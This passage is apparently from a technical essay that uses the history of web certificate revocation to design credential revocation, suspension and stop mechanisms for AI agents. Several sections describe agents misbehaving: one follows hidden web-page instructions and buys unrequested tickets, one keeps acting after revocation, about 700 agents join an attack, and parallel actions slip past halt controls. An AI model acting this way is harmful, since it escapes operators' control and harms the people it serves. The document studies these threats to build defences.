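The service also took a lot of work to run. At its busiest in 2025, it received about 340 billion requests a month. A network of servers donated by Akamai answered more than 140,000 requests a second, partly from stored copies, and Let's Encrypt's own servers handled 15,000 a second. Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025) announced that Google's authority would delay a similar change until 1 May 2026 because some users needed more time.

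Closing these OCSP services was reasonable for browsers, which have other sources of revocation data. But a program that checks revocation only through OCSP now finds no address to query in a Let's Encrypt certificate. If the program is set to soft-fail, it will accept a revoked certificate without warning.

### Shorter lifetimes

A relying party needs only a correct clock to reject an expired certificate, and a thief can't tamper with the clock as easily as they can block a revocation check. This is a large part of the case for shorter lifetimes in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which describes revocation services as unreliable and expiry dates as "incredibly reliable". Twenty-five certificate authorities voted for the ballot and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted for it.

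The maximum lifetime of a website certificate fell from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026. According to DigiCert, it will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and to 47 days on 15 March 2029. Let's Encrypt offers certificates that last about six days. Authorities don't have to provide revocation data for certificates that expire this soon, which makes sense because a signed OCSP response can itself remain valid for several days.

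Designers are considering credential lifetimes of an hour or less for agents. A thief who can perform one action a second could take 47 × 86,400 = 4,060,800 actions with a stolen credential that has 47 days left, but only 3,600 with one that has an hour left.

Shorter credential lifetimes require the issuer to sign more often. If N agents each need a new credential every T seconds, the issuer signs N/T credentials a second. The table assumes 100 million agents and a thief who steals each credential as soon as it is issued.

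| Lifetime | Actions a thief can take, at one a second | New credentials a second for 100 million agents |
|---|---|---|
| 200 days | 17,280,000 | 6 |
| 100 days | 8,640,000 | 12 |
| 47 days | 4,060,800 | 25 |
| 6 days | 518,400 | 193 |
| 1 day | 86,400 | 1,157 |
| 1 hour | 3,600 | 27,778 |
| 5 minutes | 300 | 333,333 |

Halving a credential's lifetime halves the time a thief can use it, but the issuer has to sign twice as often. A careful agent will also renew well before its credential expires. If agents with one-hour credentials renew after 30 minutes, the issuer has to sign about 55,600 credentials a second.

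A single issuer for 100 million agents with hourly credentials would need to sign about 28,000 credentials a second, far more than any web authority handles. Mozilla said in 2025 that authorities issue tens of millions of website certificates a day. Even at 50 million a day, the rate for the whole web would be about 580 a second. Let's Encrypt's share of new certificates was 54.5% in June 2026, which would be about 315 a second, so the agent issuer would need to sign nearly 90 times as fast. It also couldn't hand out stored copies, as Akamai did with OCSP answers, because each credential needs its own signature.

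The load is much smaller if operators issue credentials to their own agents. A company that runs 10,000 instances needs fewer than three new credentials a second, which an ordinary server can issue. An outside authority can then certify the operator every few weeks.

### An issuer that can never go offline

When Let's Encrypt briefly stopped issuing certificates in May 2026, existing websites kept working. But if agents renew hourly credentials every 30 minutes, some will start to fail 30 minutes into an outage, and after an hour none will have a valid credential. The issuer then becomes the kind of single point of failure that browser makers wanted to avoid when they chose soft-fail.

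Short lifetimes still fail more safely than soft-fail. Someone who floods the issuer with traffic can stop honest agents from working, but can't make a stolen credential last longer. Besides having a second issuer ready, an operator should spread out renewals so that its agents don't all request them at once after an outage.

A short lifetime also doesn't stop a thief who can renew the credential. Suppose the booking agent uses a long-lasting password to get its hourly credential, and the thief copies both. The thief can keep renewing until someone tells the issuer to refuse. This is still an improvement, because the operator has to inform one issuer instead of thousands of airlines and hotels. But the issuer must check its list of blocked agents at every renewal and refuse to renew when it can't read the list.

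### Status lists for agent credentials

Some agents will need credentials that last for days, and some relying parties will want to learn of a theft before the credential expires. For these cases, a status list is a compact alternative to the old revocation list. The issuer gives each credential a number and publishes a signed string of bits. If bit 5,207 is 1, the issuer has revoked credential 5,207. A relying party downloads the whole string, so the issuer doesn't learn which agent the relying party is checking.

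Schanck tested Let's Revoke, a web version of this idea. With 1% of a million certificates revoked, the compressed string took up 12,790 bytes. Let's Revoke is hard to introduce on the web because authorities would have to add a number to every certificate. A new agent system could include the number from the start.

At that size, the lists for 100 million agents would total about 1.3 MB. An airline that downloaded all of them every minute would receive nearly 2 GB a day, which is acceptable for a company's servers but too much for a phone. The airline could download only the lists of operators it deals with. Or the agent could fetch a recent signed statement of its own status and show it with its credential. This is stapling again, and it will work only if relying parties refuse agents that don't show the statement.

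Compressed lists are small because revocations are rare, so they grow sharply in an emergency that requires mass revocation. Schanck calculated that an authority with 180 million certificates, of which it had revoked 0.1%, would add about 0.29 MB to CRLite's data. If it revoked half of them, it would add 25.4 MB. If an operator loses control of all its agents, the agent issuer can avoid such a jump by revoking the operator's one credential instead of thousands of instance credentials. Relying parties would have to check both the operator's credential and the instance's.

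### Push notices

The issuer can also notify relying parties as soon as it revokes a credential. Existing standards, such as the OpenID Foundation's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, define these notices. A notice can arrive within seconds, but the issuer may wrongly believe that the notice has taken effect.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, showed on 16 rented servers that a revocation can be confirmed without taking effect. An identity server sent revocation notices to two receivers, and each receiver passed them on to four gateways, which decided whether an agent could use a tool. In one part of the experiment, the researchers cut the link between the second receiver and its gateways. That receiver still confirmed and saved every notice, so the revocation appeared complete to the identity server. But the receiver's four gateways let through all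 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in the test. The result was the same in all 30 repetitions and in a second run on new servers.

The next test used a working agent, based on gpt-4.1-mini, that could react to refusals. When the notices arrived properly, the agent made 31 more calls after the revocation, and the gateways refused them all. When the last link failed, it made 344 calls. All of them went through, and 145 changed files or databases.

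These numbers don't show how often notices fail in practice, because the researchers caused the fault on purpose, and the share of calls that got through depended on how they had divided the calls between gateways. But the fault is an ordinary one, since large companies often pass messages through several internal systems, any of which can lose a message. Each gateway should therefore send a signed confirmation once it starts refusing the credential, and the issuer should treat the revocation as incomplete until every gateway on its list has confirmed it.

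Confirmations let the issuer detect a problem but don't fix it. A gateway that can't receive notices should stop relying on its saved permissions after a short time. For example, the issuer can send a signed "nothing has changed" message every minute, and a gateway can refuse purchases after missing five in a row. If a revocation notice is lost, the revoked credential would then keep working at that gateway for at most five minutes.

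### Agents that run for weeks

Suppose the traveller asks the booking agent to watch fares for three weeks and buy when the price drops below 400 euros. With hourly credentials, the agent needs at least 504 renewals. A renewal may come due while the agent is suspended or in the middle of a purchase. If the agent runs on a laptop, the laptop may be closed for a weekend.

A credential that lasts three weeks would avoid these problems, but a thief could use it for up to three weeks. It is better to separate the traveller's permission from the credential. The operator keeps a record that the traveller allowed one purchase before a certain date, and this record can last the full three weeks. The agent gets a short-lived token only when it runs to check fares or buy a ticket, and each time the issuer confirms that the permission still stands. The agent still needs a lasting key to request tokens,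 and that key should be kept in hardware that prevents copying. Otherwise, a thief could steal the key instead of the token.

Software normally checks a certificate only when a connection opens, so an agent that connects with a credential that lasts an hour could keep the connection open and go on sending requests for days. The airline should close the connection when the credential expires, unless the agent has presented a new one. If a purchase is already under way, the airline can finish it but should not start another.

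### When to refuse a credential of unknown status

A single policy for every request would be too strict for fare searches or too lax for payments. A service can instead decide how old its latest evidence may be for each kind of action. It can count any signed statement from the issuer that the credential was good at a certain time, such as the credential itself when it was new, a status list or a stapled status. The rule is to refuse if the newest such statement is older than the limit:

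maximum age in minutes = loss the service can bear ÷ (largest loss per action × actions allowed per minute)

Suppose the airline can bear a loss of 2,000 euros from one stolen agent credential. It limits each agent to one purchase a minute and 400 euros a purchase. The maximum age is 2,000 ÷ (400 × 1) = 5 minutes. If an agent presents a credential that is 40 minutes old and the airline's newest status list is 12 minutes old, the airline should refuse to sell it a ticket. It can still let the agent search for flights, because a few extra searches do almost no harm. It can also hold the fare for half an hour while it tries to get a newer list.

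The calculation doesn't work for harm that has no sensible price or that nobody can undo, such as disclosing a patient's records or deleting the only copy of a file. For these actions, the service should check with the issuer that the credential is still valid when the agent makes the request, and refuse if it gets no answer. The exception is when delaying an action would do more harm than accepting it unchecked, such as when an agent reports a medical emergency. The service should accept that report even if it can't check the agent, and alert a person at the same time.

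The service can get status lists from several places so that it doesn't refuse honest agents whenever an issuer's server breaks down. The issuer signs each list, so the service can detect tampering no matter who delivers it, and it can reject an old copy by its date.

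## Stopping an agent that misbehaves with valid credentials

Suppose the traveller's booking agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and starts buying tickets nobody asked for. Certificate authorities mostly revoke certificates because a key has leaked or a name is wrong, but nobody has stolen this agent's key, and its credential correctly names travel.example. The airline, the travel company and the issuer can all still act, but each controls something different.

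### Four ways to stop an agent

| Action | Who can take it | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke the credential | The issuer, often at the operator's request | New requests to services that check for revocation | The program itself, and work that services have already accepted |
| Withdraw permissions | The traveller, the server that issues access tokens, or a service for its own systems | Particular actions, such as purchases | Anything else the agent may do, such as fare searches |
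| Halt the process | Whoever controls the machine, such as the operator or a hosting company | New decisions by that copy of the agent | Other copies, subagents and queued tasks |
| Bar the operator | Each service for itself, and issuers for future credentials | All agents under the operator's name | Agents that the same people run under another name |

The airline should usually start by withdrawing the agent's permission to buy. It can do this alone, within seconds, and without deciding who is at fault. The agent can still list what it bought and cancel those bookings, which would be harder if the issuer had already revoked the agent's credential.

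The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) gives security staff similar choices when an invoice agent makes unusual payments. They can narrow or revoke its credentials, reduce the permissions delegated to it, or require a person to approve each payment.

### Whether issuers should judge conduct

Let's Encrypt argued that certificate authorities should not police website content. In *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware*, Aas (2015) pointed out that an authority can't keep watching a site's content, whereas Google and Microsoft scan the web constantly. Content can change faster than an authority can issue or revoke a certificate, and an otherwise honest site may have a single bad page. A phisher refused by one authority can go to a less careful one. Since nearly every site needs a certificate, a mistaken refusal could also silence an honest site.

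Let's Encrypt still checked applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites until January 2019, because many people were uncomfortable with certificate authorities doing nothing. Critics thought this was too little. Sophos News (2017) published a projection that Let's Encrypt would issue more than 35,000 "PayPal" certificates by the end of that year. But Aas had the better argument, because browsers can warn users about one dangerous page without taking down the whole site.

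Certificate authorities do revoke certificates for misuse in code signing, where publishers sign their programs so that an operating system can show who made them. The CA/Browser Forum's *Proposal to make changes to revocation based on malware* listed, as a ground for revoking a certificate, "reasonable assurance" that someone had used it to sign suspect code. The CA/Browser Forum says stricter rules on suspect code took effect in April 2024.

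The proposal also required authorities to backdate some revocations. Suppose a publisher signed a legitimate program in March and malware in June. If the authority dates the revocation to the end of May, computers can keep accepting the March program while rejecting the malware. An airline could use the same method to honour the bookings an agent made before reading the malicious page and review the later ones.

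A signed program is easier to judge than an agent because everyone receives the same file and several laboratories can test it. An agent may behave well in a test and badly when it reads something new. Even with malware, it can be unclear how the code came to be signed. Members of the CA/Browser Forum (2023) discussed whether a signature on suspect code should be treated as evidence of a stolen key or of the publisher's failure to check its own software.

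An agent issuer is in much the same position as Let's Encrypt, since it sees the operator's application but not what happens at the airline. The issuer should leave most judgments about conduct to the services involved and act only on a short, published list of offences that signed records can prove. Browsers use lists to block dangerous pages, but agents have no equivalent yet. If someone creates one, it should be separate from the issuers, so that a service can ignore a doubtful entry without rejecting the credential.

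### The court order against DigiCert

In July 2024 DigiCert found that it had left out an underscore in one of its methods for checking domains through DNS. The Baseline Requirements required it to revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours. The company's incident report (Rowley, 2024) gives the sequence of events.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July, 22:36 | DigiCert tells customers that it will revoke within 24 hours |
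| 30 July, 11:33 | DigiCert learns that a customer has asked a court to stop it |
| 30 July, 19:01 | The court forbids the revocation |
| 30 July, 19:52 | DigiCert decides to give all affected customers until 3 August |
| 3 August, 20:47 | DigiCert reports that it has revoked all 83,267 certificates |

The customer was Alegeus Technologies, a healthcare business (*Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation*, 2024). It obtained a temporary restraining order, which preserves the current situation until a court can consider the case properly. According to CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), Alegeus argued that millions of people might lose access to their healthcare accounts, that the mistake was DigiCert's, and that a week's delay would do little harm.

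The court did not receive all the contract documents. Under the Baseline Requirements, customers must accept that a certificate authority may revoke a certificate immediately when the rules require it. A participant in the discussion of Rowley's report found a similar clause in a DigiCert customer agreement.

The CA/Browser Forum slides suggest requiring authorities to contest such orders, helping outsiders submit arguments to the court, and publishing the names of customers who sue. The first two are sensible, because the people who rely on a certificate are not usually parties to the case. Publishing names would punish companies for going to court, even when they had a good reason.

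The order protected one customer, but DigiCert delayed the revocation for everyone. Some customers ran critical infrastructure and could not replace their certificates in a day. DigiCert had planned to refuse every request for more time, so it had no criteria for exceptions. So many customers then claimed exceptional circumstances that its staff could not review every claim. Some customers had also mistaken the warning email for phishing, and others said they had never received it.

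One participant in the discussion said DigiCert should have revoked first and notified customers afterwards. That would have met the deadline but could have cut off essential services, and the web's rules don't let an authority suspend a website certificate temporarily. Issuers of agent credentials can allow temporary suspension from the start. It is then much easier to justify suspending an agent before notifying the customer, as long as the agent is doing serious harm and the issuer can quickly reverse a mistake.

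Mass revocation remains a practical problem. In October 2026, GoDaddy revoked 404,607 certificates over policy errors, and the affected sites included some Gibraltar government websites, according to Ahmed (2026), in *GoDaddy Revokes 404,607 SSL Certificates After Policy Errors*.

### Stopping a tree of subagents

Suppose the booking agent starts ten subagents, each of those starts ten more, and each of those starts another ten. That makes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 agents, each with its own credential. If the issuer revokes only the booking agent's credential, the other 1,110 credentials still work.

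One-hour lifetimes don't guarantee that the tree stops within an hour. If an agent can start a subagent just before its own credential expires, each level adds almost another hour. A simple rule prevents this:

child's expiry = the earlier of (time of issue + 1 hour) and the parent's expiry

| Credential | Latest time of issue without the rule | Latest expiry without the rule | Latest expiry with the rule |
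|---|---|---|---|
| Booking agent | 0:00 | 1:00 | 1:00 |
| First level of subagents | Just before 1:00 | Almost 2:00 | 1:00 |
| Second level | Just before 2:00 | Almost 3:00 | 1:00 |
| Third level | Just before 3:00 | Almost 4:00 | 1:00 |

Suppose the issuer revokes the booking agent's credential after ten minutes, but news of the revocation never reaches the subagents. Without the rule, a subagent that started just before the revocation could begin a chain that lasts until almost 3:10, three hours after the revocation. With the rule, every credential expires within 50 minutes of the revocation.

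Under this rule, a subagent that starts in the 59th minute gets a credential that lasts only one minute. The booking agent can avoid this by renewing its own credential every half hour. Subagents then renew after their parents, so refusing to renew the booking agent's credential eventually stops it and every subagent below it.

Fifty minutes is still too long for payments. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that delegated tokens last only seconds to minutes and that operators limit the length of delegation chains. It also says that revoking one delegation should invalidate all those below it. Tokens need to expire even so, because some revocation notices may not arrive. If 1% of the notices in this tree failed to arrive, about 11 subagents would keep working until their tokens expired.

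*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an earlier design called Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, in which subagents need regular proof that their parents are still active. Once the proofs stop, the subagents' authority expires without anyone contacting each one.

Some subagents work for more than one parent. Suppose a seat-search agent serves both the booking agent and a tour company's agent. If the traveller withdraws permission from the booking agent, the seat-search agent should stop working for the traveller but continue for the tour company. Revoking everything below the booking agent would cut off the tour company too, while revoking only the agents in the travel company's own system could miss subagents that run elsewhere.

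*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes treating delegations as links in a network. When someone withdraws a link, an agent loses its authority only if no other valid path connects it to a trusted source. Of the 25 combinations of workflow and input tested, 13 had agents with several parents. Revoking everything below the withdrawn link would have wrongly cut off shared agents in 320 cases.

A system needs to evaluate simultaneous withdrawals of permission together. If the traveller and the tour company both withdraw permission and the system checks each withdrawal separately, each check will count the other link as still valid. The system will then revoke nothing, even though the seat-search agent has no valid path left. If the seat-search agent is itself misbehaving, the issuer should revoke its credential even if other parents still support it.

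About 700 agents joined one attack in July 2026, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes an August report by the evaluator METR and Redwood Research. Issuers must therefore be able to revoke the credentials of whole groups. Members of a group may have different parents, so an issuer should also be able to select credentials by operator, software version or time of issue.

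### Why stop buttons can fail

Trying to halt an agent's process may not stop the agent. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that the controls for doing so were unreliable in six popular toolkits for building agents. Five of the toolkits can pause an agent until a person approves an action. In all five, a second action running in parallel could go ahead during the pause, so the person's refusal came too late to prevent it. Some tools also finished their work after the operator had cancelled the run or after its time limit had passed.

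When Khan ran live models with these toolkits, an action got through during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The problem did not occur on a set of realistic customer-service tasks, because the models made changes one at a time. The fault may therefore go unnoticed in normal use and appear when an attacker's instructions make the agent do several things at once.

Khan's solution is a separate program that every action must pass through before it reaches the outside world. It blocked all the failures Khan had measured and added about one millisecond to each change. It can't stop an action that reaches a service by another route, so the operator has to close those routes first.

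Stopping agents at other companies is harder. Agents can use a protocol called A2A to give each other tasks. According to *Airlock* (2026), A2A lets an operator cancel only one task at a time and does not guarantee that the cancellation will work. To stop a large tree of delegated tasks, an operator would have to find and cancel each one.

### Actions already under way

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains how an action can still take effect after every attempt to stop it seems to have worked. Suppose the booking agent has reserved a seat and put a payment request in a queue. The travel company cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees the process exit. The payment system then reads the queued request and buys the ticket.

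Zhu and Wang propose that each service set up a "fence", a point after which it refuses any action that depends on the withdrawn permission, including queued ones. Each service also reports what it accepted before the fence. The services then compare the messages they sent with those they received to find any still in transit.

The result is "quiescent" (nothing more can happen under the old permission), "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". If a service doesn't respond, the result is indeterminate, however long the operator waits. In Zhu and Wang's simulated tests, a scheduled action still took effect after cancellation alone, but fences blocked it.

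A fence doesn't undo earlier purchases, and stopping halfway through a transaction can make things worse. If the airline has taken the money but not issued the ticket, it should issue the ticket or refund the payment. Services should decide in advance which kinds of action to finish and which to reverse. The Coalition for Secure AI allows short grace periods for work in progress but favours rapid revocation when the risk is high.

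### When a revocation is complete

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, by Liu and colleagues, sets out what an operator needs to know before calling a revocation complete. Their experiment with lost notices showed that a saved notice is not enough, so they divide the process into six stages, which they call an outcome contract:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
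| C1 | The sender has queued a signed notice |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and saved it |
| C4 | Each gateway has started refusing the credential and sent a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect through any gateway during a set period |

The revocation is complete only if C0 is true and both C4 and C5 are true for every gateway on a list fixed in advance. C1 to C3 show only that the notice is making progress. Two revocations can have identical records up to C3 even though a gateway missed the notice in one of them, so a rule that uses only those records can't tell them apart.

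Liu and colleagues wrote a monitoring program that classifies a revocation as complete, partial, indeterminate or violated. If a forbidden action takes effect, the result stays "violated" even if a missing receipt arrives later. The program gave the right answer in all 14 fault tests, which included late receipts, conflicting evidence and restarts.

Liu and colleagues compared different rules on eight test cases, and revocation was complete in only one. A rule that accepted C3 as completion wrongly approved the other seven, and a rule that accepted C4 wrongly approved five. The full contract made no errors. The researchers designed the cases themselves, so the cases test only the program's logic.

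They also repeated the lost-notice experiment with different access-control software and got the same result. After they restored the link and the gateways confirmed the revocation, the gateways refused every call.

A second route for delivering revocation notices can help, but it can require more messages. In a simulation of 1,000 gateways with 20% of notices suppressed, direct notices with an independent repair route let through an average of 0.9 revoked calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 when gateways regularly checked a log. With 50% suppressed, the repair route still worked well but exceeded the study's preset message limit.

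The contract covers only the gateways on the list. The travel company can list its own gateways, but it may not know every airline and hotel its agent has contacted, and those companies have no duty to send receipts. The travel company should treat the revocation as incomplete at those companies until the agent's credentials have expired, along with any permissions the airlines and hotels have saved.

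### False accusations

A system that stops agents quickly also gives dishonest competitors a way to disable them. A rival of the travel company could send the issuer invented complaints just before a holiday weekend. Requiring the agent's signed requests as evidence would defeat simple forgeries, but the rival could still trick the agent into misbehaving and then report a genuine record of it.

*Optional Traps* (2026) shows how this might happen with automatic revocation. The researchers planted decoy credentials that no honest agent should need and revoked any agent that used one. In one test, the system caught three attacking agents within a minute of offering the decoys and refused their next 58 requests. In another, a legitimate agent had the correct key but chose the decoy, and the system revoked that agent too.

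A rival could plant a similar decoy on a web page and add hidden instructions telling agents to use it. An automatic alarm should therefore trigger only a brief, limited suspension. A service can block an agent from its own systems on its own evidence, but an issuer should require more before stopping the agent everywhere, such as reports from two unrelated services or evidence that the operator can confirm. The issuer should also know who made each report and ignore unsupported reports from services that have repeatedly made false ones.

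### Operators that return under new names

Revoking credentials achieves little if a dishonest operator can easily get more. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that charged other criminals thousands of dollars to sign their malware. The group used a Microsoft signing service whose certificates lasted only 72 hours. The service required applicants to prove their identities, but the group very likely used stolen ones from the US and Canada. It created hundreds of accounts and more than a thousand certificates.

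Microsoft revoked the certificates and disrupted the group's infrastructure in May 2026, about a year after the service began. TechRadar's *Microsoft takes down 'Fox Tempest' cybercrime service* reports that Microsoft also took legal action. Short lifetimes had limited how long each certificate could be used, but the group could still replace them.

Issuers can refuse credentials to known offenders. The CA/Browser Forum forbids authorities from issuing Extended Validation code-signing certificates to applicants on certain government lists of banned people and organisations. But an offender using a stolen identity won't appear on such a list, and a shared blacklist would spread any false accusation to every issuer that used it.

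Services should also limit what new operators can do. If a new identity costs a fraudster 500 euros and each one allows 2,000 euros of theft before anyone notices, barring old identities will not stop the fraud. An airline could limit a new operator to 300 euros of unsettled purchases and raise the limit as its earlier payments clear. Because this would inconvenience honest newcomers, they should be able to raise their limit by paying a refundable deposit.

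### A procedure for suspension and appeal

A service can always block an agent from its own systems. An issuer's decision affects the agent everywhere, so the issuer should publish a procedure and have operators accept it in their contracts. The following time limits would suit an agent that makes purchases:

1. **Evidence.** The service sends the agent's signed requests, its own replies and the permission the agent was using. Its logs should also show why it allowed each action and which other agents were involved. The issuer checks the signatures and looks for signs that someone tricked the agent.
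2. **Temporary suspension.** If waiting could cause serious harm, one trained employee can suspend the agent's purchases for up to 24 hours. Suspending more than 100 agents needs a second employee's approval. The suspension ends automatically unless the issuer makes a decision in time.
3. **Notice.** The issuer tells the operator as soon as the suspension starts, with the evidence and instructions for replying. It sends a signed message to the operator's software and phones a named contact. Both sides test these channels every few months, so that the operator doesn't mistake a real notice for phishing.
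4. **Decision.** Someone who did not order the suspension hears from the operator and decides within the 24 hours. The choices are to restore the agent, narrow its permissions, revoke its credential or bar the operator. Published criteria say when the issuer may allow more time, for example because patients depend on the agent.
5. **Appeal.** The operator can appeal to a person outside the issuer, who answers within five working days. That person can restore some permissions in the meantime. The operator can still go to court, so the issuer keeps the contract and an explanation of the risk to other services ready for a judge.
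6. **Record.** The issuer publishes the credential's reference number, the reason for the action, the times and the result, but not the traveller's name or trip. If the appeal succeeds, it corrects the record and notifies every service that received the original suspension.

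## Supervising issuers and removing those that fail

An issuer with a fair procedure for suspending agents may still be careless about who gets its credentials, or lie about what it has signed. An airline can't inspect every issuer whose credentials it sees. On the web, the root programs inspect authorities on behalf of everyone who uses their software. Their final penalty is distrust, which means the software stops accepting an authority's certificates.

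### How a root program supervises an authority

An authority that wants Firefox to trust it applies to Mozilla, which charges no fee and discusses the application in public. Under Mozilla's current policy, an auditor must have watched the authority generate its root key within the past five years, and audits must cover the whole period since. Mozilla can refuse an applicant without giving a reason. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) also requires that a root's value to Chrome's users exceed the risk of trusting it.

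The audits continue every year, at the authority's expense. Mozilla may remove the roots of an authority that doesn't provide a new audit statement within 15 months of the end of its last audit period, according to Mozilla's *CA/Maintenance and Enforcement*.

An authority that breaks a rule must publish an incident report on Bugzilla, Mozilla's issue tracker, even if the problem seems minor. In the report, the authority explains what went wrong, lists the affected certificates and sets dates for the repairs. It must then answer questions until the matter is resolved.

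Neither program grants exceptions to the deadlines for revoking certificates. Google told authorities in its *Chrome Root Program Update* (2024) that it had no power to grant them. Mozilla requires authorities to list every late revocation in their next audit, and it may remove those that are repeatedly late without good reason.

In March 2026, Mozilla (2026) observed that reported incidents now came less from manual mistakes and more from the design of automated systems. Agent issuers will automate nearly everything, so their supervisors should expect incidents caused by system design.

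### What the audits missed

In June 2015, while requesting a certificate for med.ucf.edu from the Chinese authority WoSign, Stephen Schrauger applied for www.ucf.edu by mistake and got that too. Schrauger then used control of a personal page under github.io to get a certificate for github.com. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* explains that applicants who had passed the check for one domain could then add any other domain to the request.

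WoSign noticed the GitHub certificates the next day because "github" was on its list of important names. It revoked them but did not look for the cause. An unrelated update fixed the flaw two months later. The ucf.edu certificate was still valid almost a year after Schrauger's report. WoSign eventually listed 33 certificates wrongly issued through this flaw and a related one.

WoSign's next audit did not mention the problem, which WoSign said was "too technical" for most auditors to find. Mozilla holds that authorities must tell their auditors about such problems, so audits give the least protection against an authority that hides them.

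Ordinary audit reports also reveal little about what the auditor tested, as Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) acknowledges. For audit periods that start in July 2027 or later, website authorities will need a second report that describes each control, how the auditor tested it and the result. These reports are confidential, and Mozilla generally expects to read them only when it has a reason to, such as an incident, so they might help explain a failure like WoSign's but not prevent it.

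Audits sometimes find problems that nobody acts on. Symantec's 2015 audits reported that unauthorised employees could issue certificates and that staff had failed to review system logs. Mozilla did not object at the time, and its *CA/Symantec Issues* concludes that it would therefore have been unreasonable to punish Symantec later for those findings alone.

### WoSign and StartCom

From 1 January 2016, authorities could no longer sign website certificates using SHA-1, a hash algorithm that had become unsafe. Browsers enforced the ban by rejecting SHA-1 certificates with a start date in 2016 or later. But the authority sets the start date, so it can backdate a certificate to get around the ban.

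Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* describes how investigators caught WoSign backdating certificates. They found 62 certificates dated Sunday, 20 December 2015, with times spread throughout the day and night. WoSign's staff normally issued this type by hand during the working week, and the times on other certificates showed a gap for lunch. Six of the 62 also contained Certificate Transparency timestamps from 10 to 28 days after their start dates, while the usual gap was under three hours. Mozilla's final list had 64 backdated certificates from WoSign and two from StartCom, an Israeli authority.

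StartCom had issued its two certificates for the Australian payment company Tyro. Tyro's old certificate expired on 7 June 2016, and the new one appeared in a public log the next day. Its start date was the previous 20 December, when StartCom's website was closed for an upgrade. StartCom could have asked browser makers for permission instead. In February, after a public discussion, they had reluctantly agreed to let Symantec issue SHA-1 certificates to another payment company, Worldpay.

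By November 2015, WoSign had secretly bought all of StartCom through companies in Britain and Hong Kong. Mozilla's rules required WoSign to disclose the purchase, but WoSign denied it. A lawyer confirmed the sale from Israeli company records, and StartCom's certificates also showed that its systems had changed. WoSign's serial numbers always started with a digit from 1 to 6, an odd pattern that StartCom's began to follow in December 2015. The days when StartCom issued few certificates also moved from Friday and Saturday, the Israeli weekend, to Saturday and Sunday.

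WoSign offered to issue certificates only for the Chinese market. Chrome had accepted similar limits for French and Indian government authorities, but Mozilla refused because its users in China needed the same protection as everyone else. Mozilla was right. Restricting which names an authority can certify limits the damage from its mistakes, but people who visit sites under those names would still depend on an authority that lies.

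Mozilla and Chrome both rejected new WoSign and StartCom certificates from 21 October 2016. Mozilla relied on the start date stated in each certificate, even though WoSign had faked start dates before, and threatened immediate removal if it happened again (*Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates*, 2016). Mozilla also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign. Chrome was stricter, accepting older certificates only if they met its logging rules or belonged to certain known customers, and it reduced these exceptions in later versions (Whalley, *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*, 2016).

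Mozilla had proposed that the two authorities wait at least a year before reapplying. In the public discussion of Markham's (2016) post *WoSign and StartCom*, one participant asked why they should wait if a thorough audit could show that they were fit to return. Another answered that an auditor can judge only what has already happened. A waiting period therefore makes sense if the authority has to operate under audit while it waits. Andrew Ayer argued that the authorities should also need new roots, since nobody could be sure of having found every bad certificate under the old ones. Mozilla eventually let WoSign apply with new roots from June 2017, after it had completed a list of repairs.

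### Symantec

The public learned in 2015 that Symantec staff had for years issued test certificates for domains that belonged to others, including Google. In January 2017 Google began asking about another set of 127 certificates. ma.ttias.be's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* quotes Google saying the number grew to at least 30,000 as Symantec answered Google's questions.

Most of the 30,000 certificates were not known to be false, but nobody could be sure that the applicants had been checked properly. Symantec had let four outside partners do the checks, much as Comodo had with its resellers. Symantec's own figures for active certificates that relied on those partners add up to 31,489.

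CrossCert, the partner responsible for the original 127 certificates, had a clean audit for July 2015 to June 2016. Symantec found that all 127 dated from before June 2012 or after June 2016, so the audit did not cover them.

In March 2017, Google first proposed accepting Symantec's certificates for shorter and shorter periods. The SSL Store, which sold Symantec certificates, says in *There Are No Winners in the Google/Symantec Feud* that new ones would have lasted at most nine months. The final plan instead removed the old certificates in stages (Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates*, 2017; Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*; Mozilla's list of Symantec issues).

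| Planned date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2017 | An independently run system takes over issuing |
| January 2018 | Firefox 58 shows website developers a warning |
| April and May 2018 | Chrome 66 and Firefox 60 reject certificates issued before June 2016 |
| October 2018 | Chrome 70 and Firefox 63 reject the rest |

DigiCert agreed in August 2017 to buy Symantec's certificate business for about 950 million dollars and a stake in DigiCert. It then ran the new system and replaced customers' certificates. Mozilla still postponed the last stage of removing trust in Symantec's certificates because too many popular sites had not switched.

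Symantec had more time than WoSign because of its size. Google learned of WoSign's GitHub certificate on 17 August 2016 and refused new WoSign certificates from 21 October, about nine weeks later. Symantec had more than ten months from Google's first questions until it had to hand over issuing. It also helped to set the terms of its penalty. Gervase Markham of Mozilla (Gerv, 2017) expected "a 3-way conversation between Symantec, Google and Mozilla" about the details.

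When a browser blocks a large authority, users see warnings on many popular sites and may blame the browser. This risk falls mostly on the first browser to act. In a July message, Gerv (2017) explained that choosing an earlier date than Google's would mean "leading on compatibility risk" and would need wider approval within Mozilla.

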